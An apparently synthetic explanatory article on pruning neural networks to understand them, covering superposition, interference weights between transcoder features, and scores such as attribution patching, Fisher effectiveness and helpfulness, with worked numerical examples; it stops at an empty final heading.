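# Pruning neural networks by measuring which internal interactions matter on the training data

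## Why prune a network to understand it, and where the noise comes from

Pruning means removing connections or whole components from a trained neural network. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mostly to make them smaller, faster or better at handling new data. More recently, researchers have also pruned networks to understand them. They measure which internal connections matter on a given dataset, delete the others, and try to use what remains to explain how the network arrives at its answers.

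This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, roughly as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Developers and users keep finding capabilities in language models, some of them harmful, years after training has ended. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) opens with this problem, which is part of the case for mechanistic interpretability. A readable description of the computation might explain known safety problems and help people anticipate others.

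### Parts, connections and measures

A neural network transforms a list of numbers in stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The weights, which are learned during training and then fixed, determine how strongly each value in one layer affects each value in the next. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Unlike activations, weights stay the same for every input, so a description of the network in terms of its weights would hold for all inputs.

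Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. An embedding matrix first converts each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information by reading from it and writing to it through linear maps. Attention heads move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of neurons. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns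 these into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a component's output reaches every later component directly, not just those in the next layer, so it is natural to draw the network as a graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, or individual neurons at a finer grain. Each edge is an interaction, the direct effect of one part on another. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that a researcher keeps as the explanation of some behaviour. To find out whether an edge belongs in the circuit, the researcher ablates it by replacing the value that passes along it with zero, an average or some other stand-in. Any change in the output shows what the edge was contributing.

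Two common measures of that change are cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the data. KL divergence compares the original network's probabilities *p* with the pruned network's *q*, regardless of which token is correct, by summing *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. With natural logarithms, both measures are in nats. If only two tokens are possible, the original network might give each a probability of 0.5, while a pruned version gives 0.9 to the correct one. The loss then falls from 0.69 nats to 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.51 nats, so the pruned version is a better predictor but a poor copy of the original.

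### From compression to explanation

People who prune for compression want the smaller network to predict well and care little whether it closely copies the original. The simplest rule is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) argued that size is an unreliable guide to importance. It defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error caused by deleting it, and estimated this from second derivatives of the error because deleting every weight in turn would have taken too long. In a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 free parameters, about 60% could be deleted with almost no change in performance after retraining. The estimates were close to the actual increase in error for roughly the first 800 deletions, but too low after that, in part because the method treated each deletion as independent of the others.

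Their aims were speed and generalisation, but they also used the method to examine a network. When they plotted the saliencies in an older digit recogniser with 10,000 parameters, they were surprised to find that whole groups of weights were expendable. They removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters, and the classification error on the test set fell.

Three years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* dropped the assumption of independence and adjusted the surviving weights after each deletion, a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They tested it on a nine-weight network for XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Theirs was the only method that picked the correct weight to delete whichever starting point they tried. In the case they show in detail, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each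 deleted a wrong weight, and further training could not repair the damage. On the three MONK's problems, a set of small logical benchmarks, they cut networks from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. They suggested that networks this small are simple enough to recover the logical rules that generated the data from them, which would partly answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible.

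Little came of that suggestion for a long time, and most pruning research aimed at compression. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recount that magnitude pruning with retraining could eventually remove around ninety percent of the parameters of vision models without hurting accuracy. Work on the lottery ticket hypothesis then showed that researchers could train the surviving subnetwork by itself from its original starting values. These results establish that many of a trained network's weights can be removed. They are much weaker evidence about how the original network worked, because retraining produces a new network, which may reach the same answers in a different way.

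Circuit discovery later adopted pruning as a way to understand networks. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges from the graph as long as the output stays close to the original's, without changing the remaining weights. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues note that their techniques generally make the network slower to run, so saving computing time is not a reason to use them.

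Pruning for understanding also measures success differently from pruning for compression. ACDC is usually run to minimise KL divergence from the original network's output, mistakes included. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower its performance on the tasks that researchers study. An engineer who wants a compact model has good reason to drop these heads, but an explanation that omits them describes a better network than the real one. ACDC tended to miss them, and recovered them only when its threshold for removing an edge was very low. Anyone who prunes to understand a network therefore has to decide whether harmful parts belong in the explanation, and this decision comes up constantly when pruning single connections between features.

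### How features come to share dimensions

Training only reduces the loss, so it is odd that it leaves harmful connections behind. The usual explanation is based on how networks store information.

In this literature, a feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one recognisable property of the input. Word embeddings are the classic example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction. Neurons that each correspond to one feature would be convenient, but they seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

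*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in very small networks how this can come about. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions holds only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but a large space holds a great many that are nearly at right angles, and a network can assign a feature to each. These features interfere with each other, so when one is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears to be slightly active too. Whether storing more features is worth the interference depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature occurs. When a network with two dimensions was trained on five features that were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, the network packed in more of them. A purely linear network never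 gains from superposition, but the toy networks did because a ReLU at the output could filter out some of the noise.

If features do not line up with neurons, researchers have to recover them before studying how they interact. A common tool is the transcoder, a wide layer trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. These units serve as the features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a variant that spans several layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. Their largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was nearly 22%, and this error carries over to any statement about connections between the transcoder's features.

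A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one vector and writes to it along another. The direct connection from a source feature to a target feature in a later layer is a virtual weight, the inner product of the source's writing vector and the target's reading vector. The 2021 framework paper introduced virtual weights for whole layers, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one. A virtual weight describes a real effect and is the same for every input, although it is not stored in the model's files.

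The stream is narrow, however. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and just as many neurons above read from it. So many reading and writing vectors cannot all be at right angles, and any two that aren't have a nonzero inner product. Nearly every feature therefore has some virtual weight to nearly every later feature, whether or not the connection is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe this as weight superposition and call the unwanted connections interference weights.

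Virtual weights between seemingly unrelated features can be large. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of these weights led to features with no clear relation to games. A large virtual weight can also connect two features that never occur together on real text, in which case it has no effect on that text.

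### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example needs only school geometry. Take the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses an input *x* to fewer dimensions with a matrix *W* and then tries to restore it with the same matrix transposed. With the bias set to zero, the output is

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x*).

Suppose a network has three features, each either 0 or 1, and a middle layer with two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. If the directions are unit vectors, the inner product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5.

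Olah and colleagues suggest viewing this network as the simplest possible circuit, one that passes each feature through unchanged. The virtual weights between input and output features are the entries of *U* = *W*ᵀ*W*. For an identity circuit, *U* should have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but the triangle gives 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 in the other six entries. No other arrangement can produce the identity either, because *W* maps the features into two dimensions, so *U* has rank at most two, while the three-by-three identity matrix has rank three.

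Here is what the network does with one, two and three active features.

| Input | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the unwanted weights push the other two outputs below zero, which ReLU sets to zero, so the result is exact. When two features are active, each reduces the other's output to half its correct value. When all three are active, their contributions cancel and every output is zero. This tradeoff is reasonable for rare features, because the inputs that the network handles badly hardly ever occur.

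Setting just the virtual weight from feature 2 to output 1 to zero changes nothing on (1, 0, 0), or on (0, 1, 0), where ReLU was already clipping output 1. On (1, 1, 0), it raises the first output from 0.5 to its correct value of 1, and the squared error drops from 0.5 to 0.25. So the weight matters only on data in which features 1 and 2 occur together, and there it increases the error. If they occur together without feature 3 in 1% of inputs, removing the weight lowers the average error by 0.0025.

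We could not have seen this from *U* alone. If features 1 and 2 sometimes coincide in a dataset and feature 3 always appears by itself, the two weights between features 1 and 2 are harmful and the other four off-diagonal weights are idle, although all six equal −0.5. We need the data to distinguish them, which is the basic reason for measuring interactions on a dataset before pruning.

The deletion also has no equivalent in the original network. *W* contains six numbers and *U* contains nine, and any change to *W* that brings one entry of *U* to zero will disturb others. Turner and colleagues note that in real transformers, too, ablating one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the model's own parameters. Researchers are instead pruning an expanded version of the network, with a separate number for every pair of features. That version can easily stay larger than the original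 after pruning, which would make it useless for compression but not necessarily for explanation.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

So far "unwanted" has been an informal word. Olah and colleagues offer two ways of making it precise.

The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, roughly the value the connection would have without the bottleneck. Interference is the observed weight minus the ideal one. In the triangle, the ideal weights form the identity matrix, so the interference is −0.5 in each off-diagonal entry and zero on the diagonal, whatever the dataset.

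The second definition counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Turner and colleagues use this definition for their transformer, and they call the average change in loss the weight's helpfulness. The second definition sorts whole weights into two groups, whereas the first splits each weight into a wanted and an unwanted portion.

The two definitions agree on the off-diagonal weights of the triangle, but they differ when a connection should exist and its weight is the wrong size. Suppose a weight should be 1 and superposition has shrunk it to 0.7. Under the first definition, it contains −0.3 of interference, but under the second, the whole weight is real because removing it would raise the loss.

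The three-feature network shows a difficulty with each definition. The obvious way to find ideal weights in a model whose intended circuit is unknown is to free every entry of *U* from the bottleneck and continue training. This would achieve nothing on data with one active feature at a time, because ReLU clips the outputs in question to zero whenever the off-diagonal weight is zero or negative, so training would leave the weights at −0.5. Pushing them towards zero requires something besides the data, and Olah and colleagues mention a learned mask with a small penalty on every weight it keeps. They add that continued training could also create connections that the original network was never approximating.

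The second definition tests weights one at a time, but their effects don't simply add up. On the input (1, 1, 1), removing the weight from feature 2 to output 1 reduces the squared error by 0.75, and so does removing the weight from feature 3 to output 1. Removing both reduces it by 1, not 1.5. Optimal Brain Damage reports the same kind of discrepancy in its digit recogniser. A ranking of individual weights is therefore only an approximate guide to the effect of removing thousands of them at once.

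It is also unclear whether interference weights are safe to discard. They are real connections in the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a mistake. An attacker would look for combinations of features that the dataset lacks. If a researcher prunes the weight between features 1 and 2 as idle, and an attacker then finds an input that activates both, the original network will make a mistake that the pruned one does not. Olah and colleagues think alignment research, which studies the goals and dispositions a model has acquired, can probably ignore interference for the most part, but they write that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. They present the note as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

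Both definitions also take a great deal of computation to apply. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features, fewer than in Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku, form a hundred trillion ordered pairs. The first definition requires storing and training a matrix with about that many entries. The second requires a separate ablation for every entry, averaged over enough text to distinguish a small effect from chance.

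## Scoring how much each interaction matters on the data

Ablating a hundred trillion feature pairs one at a time is infeasible, so researchers rank interactions with scores that take less compute and directly ablate only small samples. The scores are meant to estimate one of two quantities. Effectiveness is how much an interaction changes the model's output distribution, averaged over the data. Helpfulness is how much removing the interaction raises the loss on average, so it is negative when the interaction is harmful. An interaction with no effect on the output has zero helpfulness, but one with a large effect may be helpful or harmful.

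Many of the examples below come from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in which Turner and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer and rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. That is few enough to score every weight, at least with the methods that need less compute.

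### Weight size and coactivation

The easiest score to compute for a virtual weight *w* is its absolute value, |*w*|, which needs no data and takes one matrix multiplication for a whole group of weights. But it ignores which inputs occur. In the one-layer model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Size also does little to distinguish among the direct weights from "IN", since the median is about a third of the largest. For transcoder features, the scale of the weights is also arbitrary. Halving a feature's activation and doubling the vector it writes leaves the network's computation unchanged but doubles every weight leaving that feature.

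Still, the largest weights are sometimes the ones that matter. The same model has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights lower the loss. Small weights can matter too, which is why Hassibi and Stork objected to ranking ordinary parameters by size.

An obvious repair is to multiply each weight by a measure of how much the network uses it. Ameisen and colleagues did this with expected residual attribution (ERA). For a source feature *i* with activation *a*ᵢ, a target feature *j* with activation *a*ⱼ, and a virtual weight *V*ᵢⱼ between them,

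ERA = E[1(*a*ⱼ > 0) *a*ᵢ] × *V*ᵢⱼ.

E is the average over all tokens in the dataset, and 1(*a*ⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The product *a*ᵢ*V*ᵢⱼ is the amount that the source adds to the target's input on one token, so ERA averages that amount and counts it only where the target fires. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues also weighted each token by the target's activation. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

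TWERA = (E[*a*ⱼ*a*ᵢ] / E[*a*ⱼ]) × *V*ᵢⱼ.

Because of the division, TWERA favours sources that are usually active when the target fires, however rare the target is, while ERA favours pairs that often fire together. Suppose the source fires with activation 2 on 1% of tokens, the target fires with activation 1 on a tenth of those tokens and nowhere else, and the weight is 0.5. ERA is then 0.001 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.001, while TWERA is 1, the source's full contribution whenever the target fires. If the target also fires with activation 1 on nine times as many tokens where the source is inactive, ERA stays at 0.001 and TWERA drops to 0.1.

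Computing either score takes one pass over a body of text and a running sum for each pair of features that fire together. Olah and colleagues list an even simpler variant that counts how often a weight has any effect. The main weakness of these scores is that coactivation statistics can affect them far more than the weight does. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with strong TWERA values, so the score did more than filter out large interference weights. The scores can also understate inhibition, because when a weight keeps its target switched off, *a*ⱼ is zero on exactly the tokens where the weight has its effect, and those tokens add nothing to the score. Neither score measures effects beyond the target feature, which may itself have no influence on the output.

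### Following the effect to the output with gradients

Gradients can trace an interaction's effect through the rest of the network. Researchers developed gradient scores for edges between attention heads and MLP layers as a shortcut for activation patching, which is ablation with a replacement value from a second prompt. While the model runs on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", one edge carries the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". The patching score is the resulting change in, for instance, the gap between the probabilities of "are" and "is". Activation patching requires matched pairs of prompts and a separate forward pass for every edge on every pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion nodes in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt, where each node is a neuron at one token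 position.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced all these passes with a linear approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, let *z* be the output of *u* on the clean prompt and *z′* its output on the corrupted one. Then

EAP score = (*z′* − *z*) · ∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply *z* and *z′* for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. After that, each edge costs only a dot product. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which scores whole components in the same way, the calculation takes a single line of code.

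The approximation is good as long as the loss is nearly linear between *z* and *z′*, but attention often breaks this condition. For example, if a head chooses between two positions and one scores 6 higher than the other on the clean prompt, the softmax gives it 99.75% of the attention. If the corrupted prompt removes the difference, its share drops to 50%. The slope of the softmax at the clean value is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 6 × 0.0025, or 1.5 percentage points, when the real drop is nearly 50. Because the softmax is saturated at the clean value, the approximation can make an edge that matters a great deal seem unimportant.

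Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this error by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. They call the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. With *x* and *x′* as the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* as the number of blends,

EAP-IG score = (*z′* − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇*L*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*.

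They found *m* = 5 to be enough, which makes the method up to five times slower than EAP. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points gives an estimated drop of 35 percentage points, which is less than the actual drop of 50 but large enough to show that the edge matters.

Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the measure. The divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP scores every edge at zero. The blended prompts avoid that point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives a reason to use KL, which is that researchers usually judge the finished circuit by the same divergence.

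Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings and found a fairly weak relationship, with an *R*² of 0.27. EAP estimated the typical effect at about twice its real size. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring edges was better on average than ACDC at recovering circuits previously found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, always higher than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the true ranking of all edges. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, where mistakes most affect a small circuit.

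The choice of model can matter just as much. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with direct patching in two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gradient score on a new model is therefore worth checking by patching a sample of the model's components directly.

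Cancellation causes another kind of error. A component can raise the loss directly and lower it indirectly through later layers. If these effects are +1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by a tenth reduces the total to 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores, which takes one backward pass per layer. For saturated attention, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it, which adds less compute than two forward passes. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel, but the score then has no sign.

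A more general correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. If patching changes an activation by δ, the linear estimate misses ½δᵀ*H*δ plus smaller terms, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) computed this term with one extra backward pass per component. They found that most of the curvature comes from later parts of the network rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. A correction based on the local nonlinearity alone gave errors above 750%.

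They measured the error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Uncorrected attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task of identifying the right name in a sentence, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error only fell from 60.8% to about 57%. In Pythia-410M on the name task, one correction step overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. To save computation, they suggest correcting only the components whose second-order term is large compared with the linear estimate. One such component, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens, ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by the linear score, and the correction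 moved it up to 12th.

### The older second-order saliencies

Second derivatives were also the basis of Optimal Brain Damage, though there they concern the network's parameters and not its activations on a pair of prompts. Let *u*ₖ be a parameter, *g*ₖ the gradient of the training error with respect to it, and *H* the Hessian over all parameters. Setting *u*ₖ to zero changes the error by about −*g*ₖ*u*ₖ + ½*H*ₖₖ*u*ₖ². Le Cun, Denker and Solla assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. That leaves

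saliency = ½*H*ₖₖ*u*ₖ².

The score needs training data but no corrupted prompts. It uses only the diagonal of *H*, which takes about as much work to obtain as an ordinary gradient. This is where the assumption of independent deletions comes in. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the full Hessian, and its saliency is

*u*ₖ² / (2[*H*⁻¹]ₖₖ),

the rise in error after the remaining weights have made their best adjustment. The difference can be large. Take two weights, both equal to 1, in a Hessian with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 0.095, because the surviving weight can do most of the work of the deleted one.

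Hassibi and Stork build the inverse Hessian recursively from the training data, but it still has one entry for every pair of weights. For the one-layer model's 331 million virtual weights, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries. Like retraining, the adjustment produces a new network.

Neither saliency can identify harmful weights. At a minimum of the error, the second derivative in any direction is zero or positive, so the predicted change in error is never negative. That is reasonable for free parameters, because training would have shrunk or reversed a harmful one. But virtual weights are products of parameters, so training cannot adjust them independently. It can bring the gradient to zero for all 2.9 million parameters of the small transformer while leaving it well away from zero for many of the 331 million virtual weights. The first-order term, which Optimal Brain Damage drops, therefore indicates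 which virtual weights are harmful.

### Effectiveness

For a virtual weight, Turner and colleagues compute a second-order approximation of the KL divergence between the full model's output and its output without that weight. The derivation takes a few lines for a weight into a single logit.

Suppose a weight *w* leads to the logit of token *j*, and let *s* be the activation of its source at some position. If the source is a token, *s* is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere, and if it is a feature, *s* is the feature's activation. The weight adds *sw* to one logit. The full model gives token *j* the probability *p*ⱼ. Without the weight, the denominator of the softmax shrinks by the factor

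*r* = 1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e^(−*sw*)).

The probability of *j* becomes *p*ⱼe^(−*sw*)/*r*, and every other probability grows by a factor of 1/*r*. Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = ln *r* + *p*ⱼ*sw*.

When *sw* is small, ln *r* is approximately −*p*ⱼ*sw* + ½*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)(*sw*)². The terms in *p*ⱼ*sw* cancel, and averaging what remains over the data gives

effectiveness = ½*w*² E[*s*²*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)].

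The coactivation scores lack the factor *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). This factor is close to zero when token *j* is very unlikely or already certain, so a large weight towards an implausible token gets a low score. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" scores about three orders of magnitude below the most effective weights from "IN". The second highest of those leads to "E", the token that completes ACETYLCHOLINE.

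For a weight that affects many logits at once, the score takes the general form ½E[Var(*a*)], where *a* is the list of changes the weight makes to the logits and Var is the variance of those changes across tokens, using the model's own probabilities for the tokens. Turner and colleagues call the score Fisher effectiveness, after the Fisher information matrix, which contains the second derivatives of this KL divergence. At a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are equal in expectation, so the score derives directly from Optimal Brain Damage.

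Scoring weights into logits takes little compute because *w* is outside the average. A single run over the text, using only forward passes, accumulates E[*s*²*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)] for every source and target at once, and each average is multiplied by ½*w*² at the end. Turner and colleagues used 2²⁹ tokens, about 537 million. They put little emphasis on the change from ERA to this score because a suitably adapted version of expected attribution gives similar values.

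The estimate is least accurate for strong weights. If *p*ⱼ = 0.02 and *sw* = 2, the weight multiplies the odds of token *j* by about 7.4, and the Fisher estimate is ½ × 0.02 × 0.98 × 4 = 0.039 nats. Since *r* = 0.9827 and ln *r* = −0.0174, the exact KL divergence is −0.0174 + 0.04 = 0.023 nats. The estimate is about 70% too high because it ignores how little probability token *j* has left to lose when the weight is removed.

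With strong inhibition, the error goes the other way, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a weight contributes −5 to a token's logit and holds its probability down to 0.001. The Fisher estimate is 0.012 nats. Without the weight, the probability would rise to 0.13, and the exact divergence is 0.13 nats, about ten times the estimate. The formula uses the probability with the weight in place, so the more strongly a weight suppresses a token, the less of its effect the formula captures. This may partly explain why negative feature-to-logit weights were the only group where pruning by effectiveness did not clearly beat pruning by size.

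### Weights into features

A weight into a transcoder feature affects the output only through that feature. These features use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A linear estimate assumes that removing *sw* from a feature's input doesn't turn the feature on or off. Under this assumption, the removal changes the activation of an active feature by *sw* and has no effect on an inactive one.

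Turner and colleagues instead subtract the contribution and pass the result through the threshold again. If *f* is the feature's activation and *f*ₚᵣₑ is its input before the threshold, the effect of the weight is

Δ*f* = *f* − JumpReLU(*f*ₚᵣₑ − *sw*).

This calculation is counterfactual because it shows what the feature would have done without the weight. The four cases below use a threshold of 1.

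| Input with the weight | Contribution *sw* | Input without the weight | Linear estimate of Δ*f* | Counterfactual Δ*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Both methods agree far above the threshold. Near it, the linear estimate can be too low or too high because it doesn't account for the feature switching off. In the last row, the weight keeps the feature from firing. The linear estimate gives the weight a score of zero, although the feature would fire at 1.5 without it.

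The counterfactual calculation matters for at least one feature in the one-layer model, which fires on newlines inside blocks of code declarations. Its strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens. Attention contributes about as much input to the feature at whitespace as at newlines, but the negative weights keep the feature from firing strongly at whitespace. Effectiveness, when calculated counterfactually, ranks these weights near the top. A linear score would miss them wherever they kept the feature off completely.

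Given Δ*f*, effectiveness is ½E[Δ*f*² Var(*v*)], where *v* is the list of the feature's effects on the logits. The weight no longer factors out of the average, so each weight needs its own calculation over the tokens. This is feasible because a weight has no effect when its source is inactive, and sources are inactive most of the time.

Weights that shape attention patterns need similar treatment, since the attention softmax saturates too. If a position receives a share *A* of a head's attention and the weight contributes *sw* to its score, removing the weight shrinks the softmax denominator by the factor 1 − *A*(1 − e^(−*sw*)), exactly as for the logits. With *A* = 0.5 and *sw* = 1, the share falls to 0.27. To estimate how this shift affects the logits, Turner and colleagues assume that no feature switches on or off as a result, treat repeated uses of the same token as independent, and ignore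 correlations between features. The scores for these weights are therefore rougher than those for weights into logits.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the most direct score, since it is the change in loss itself. For a weight into one logit, it too has an exact formula. The loss at a position is the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the logit of the correct token. If *j* is not the correct token, removing the weight changes only the denominator, and the loss changes by ln *r*. If *j* is correct, its own logit also drops by *sw*, and the loss changes by *sw* + ln *r*. Averaging over the data gives

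helpfulness = E[log(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e^(−*sw*))) + *sw* when *j* is the correct token].

In the earlier case, with *p*ⱼ = 0.02 and *sw* = 2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.017 nats wherever *j* is wrong and raises it by 1.98 nats wherever *j* is right. The weight therefore reduces the average loss only if 2 × (the fraction of the time *j* is correct) is greater than 0.0174, which means *j* must be correct at more than about 0.87% of the positions where the source is active. The model can overestimate the probability of *j* by a factor of two in these contexts and still have a lower average loss with the weight than without it.

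Rewriting the formula shows how helpfulness relates to the cheaper scores. Let *c*ⱼ be 1 when *j* is correct and 0 otherwise. Because ln *r* equals the KL divergence minus *p*ⱼ*sw*,

helpfulness = E[KL] + E[*sw*(*c*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)].

Effectiveness estimates the first average. The second is the linear term that a gradient score would give for setting the contribution to zero. If token *j* appears exactly as often as the model predicts at each strength of the source's activation, the second average is zero, so helpfulness equals the KL divergence and the weight can't be harmful. A positive weight does harm only when the model overestimates its target by enough to outweigh the KL term. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an extreme case because "utions" is never correct there, so any probability the model gives it is an overestimate.

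The same example shows how a second-order correction can overshoot, as it did for Zhang and Wang in Pythia-410M. Where *j* is wrong, the linear estimate of the change in loss is −0.040 nats, more than double the exact change of −0.017. Adding the second-order term of 0.039 brings the estimate to −0.001, which is almost zero.

No such shortcut exists for measuring the helpfulness of weights into features or attention patterns. Each weight requires a separate run over the text with that weight ablated, so Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for selected and randomly sampled weights, mostly over a billion tokens.

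They needed so many tokens because most weights help in some places and hurt in others. If, for the same weight, *j* is correct on 1% of the positions where the source is active, slightly above break-even, the weight's average helpfulness on those positions is 0.0026 nats. In every 100 such positions, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.017 on about 99 and raises it by 1.98 on one, so the standard deviation is about 0.2. A 95% confidence interval therefore excludes zero only after about 23,000 positions with the source active. If the source is active on one token in 100,000, collecting that many positions takes 2.3 billion tokens of text.

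Such a weight is also not unusually weak. Its average helpfulness over all tokens would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The one-layer model's loss is about 4.94 nats lower than it would be if the model gave every token the same probability, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats for each of its 331 million virtual weights if divided equally. Turner and colleagues use this figure as one benchmark for whether an effect is large enough to matter, because with a billion tokens even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. When they split the data for individual weights into batches of 16,384 tokens, the changes in loss typically spread widely on both sides of zero, even for weights that were clearly helpful on average.

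Gradient scores have the same problem with signs. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of data from the same task. In GPT-2 on the name task, 9.1% of edges with nonnegligible scores changed sign between samples, and in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did. They then resampled the data repeatedly and kept only edges whose confidence interval lay on one side of a threshold. Their formula for the interval divides the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples, although that spread is already an estimate of the standard error. With ten resamples, the interval is about a third of its proper width, so they probably kept some unstable edges.

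### Effects that appear only together

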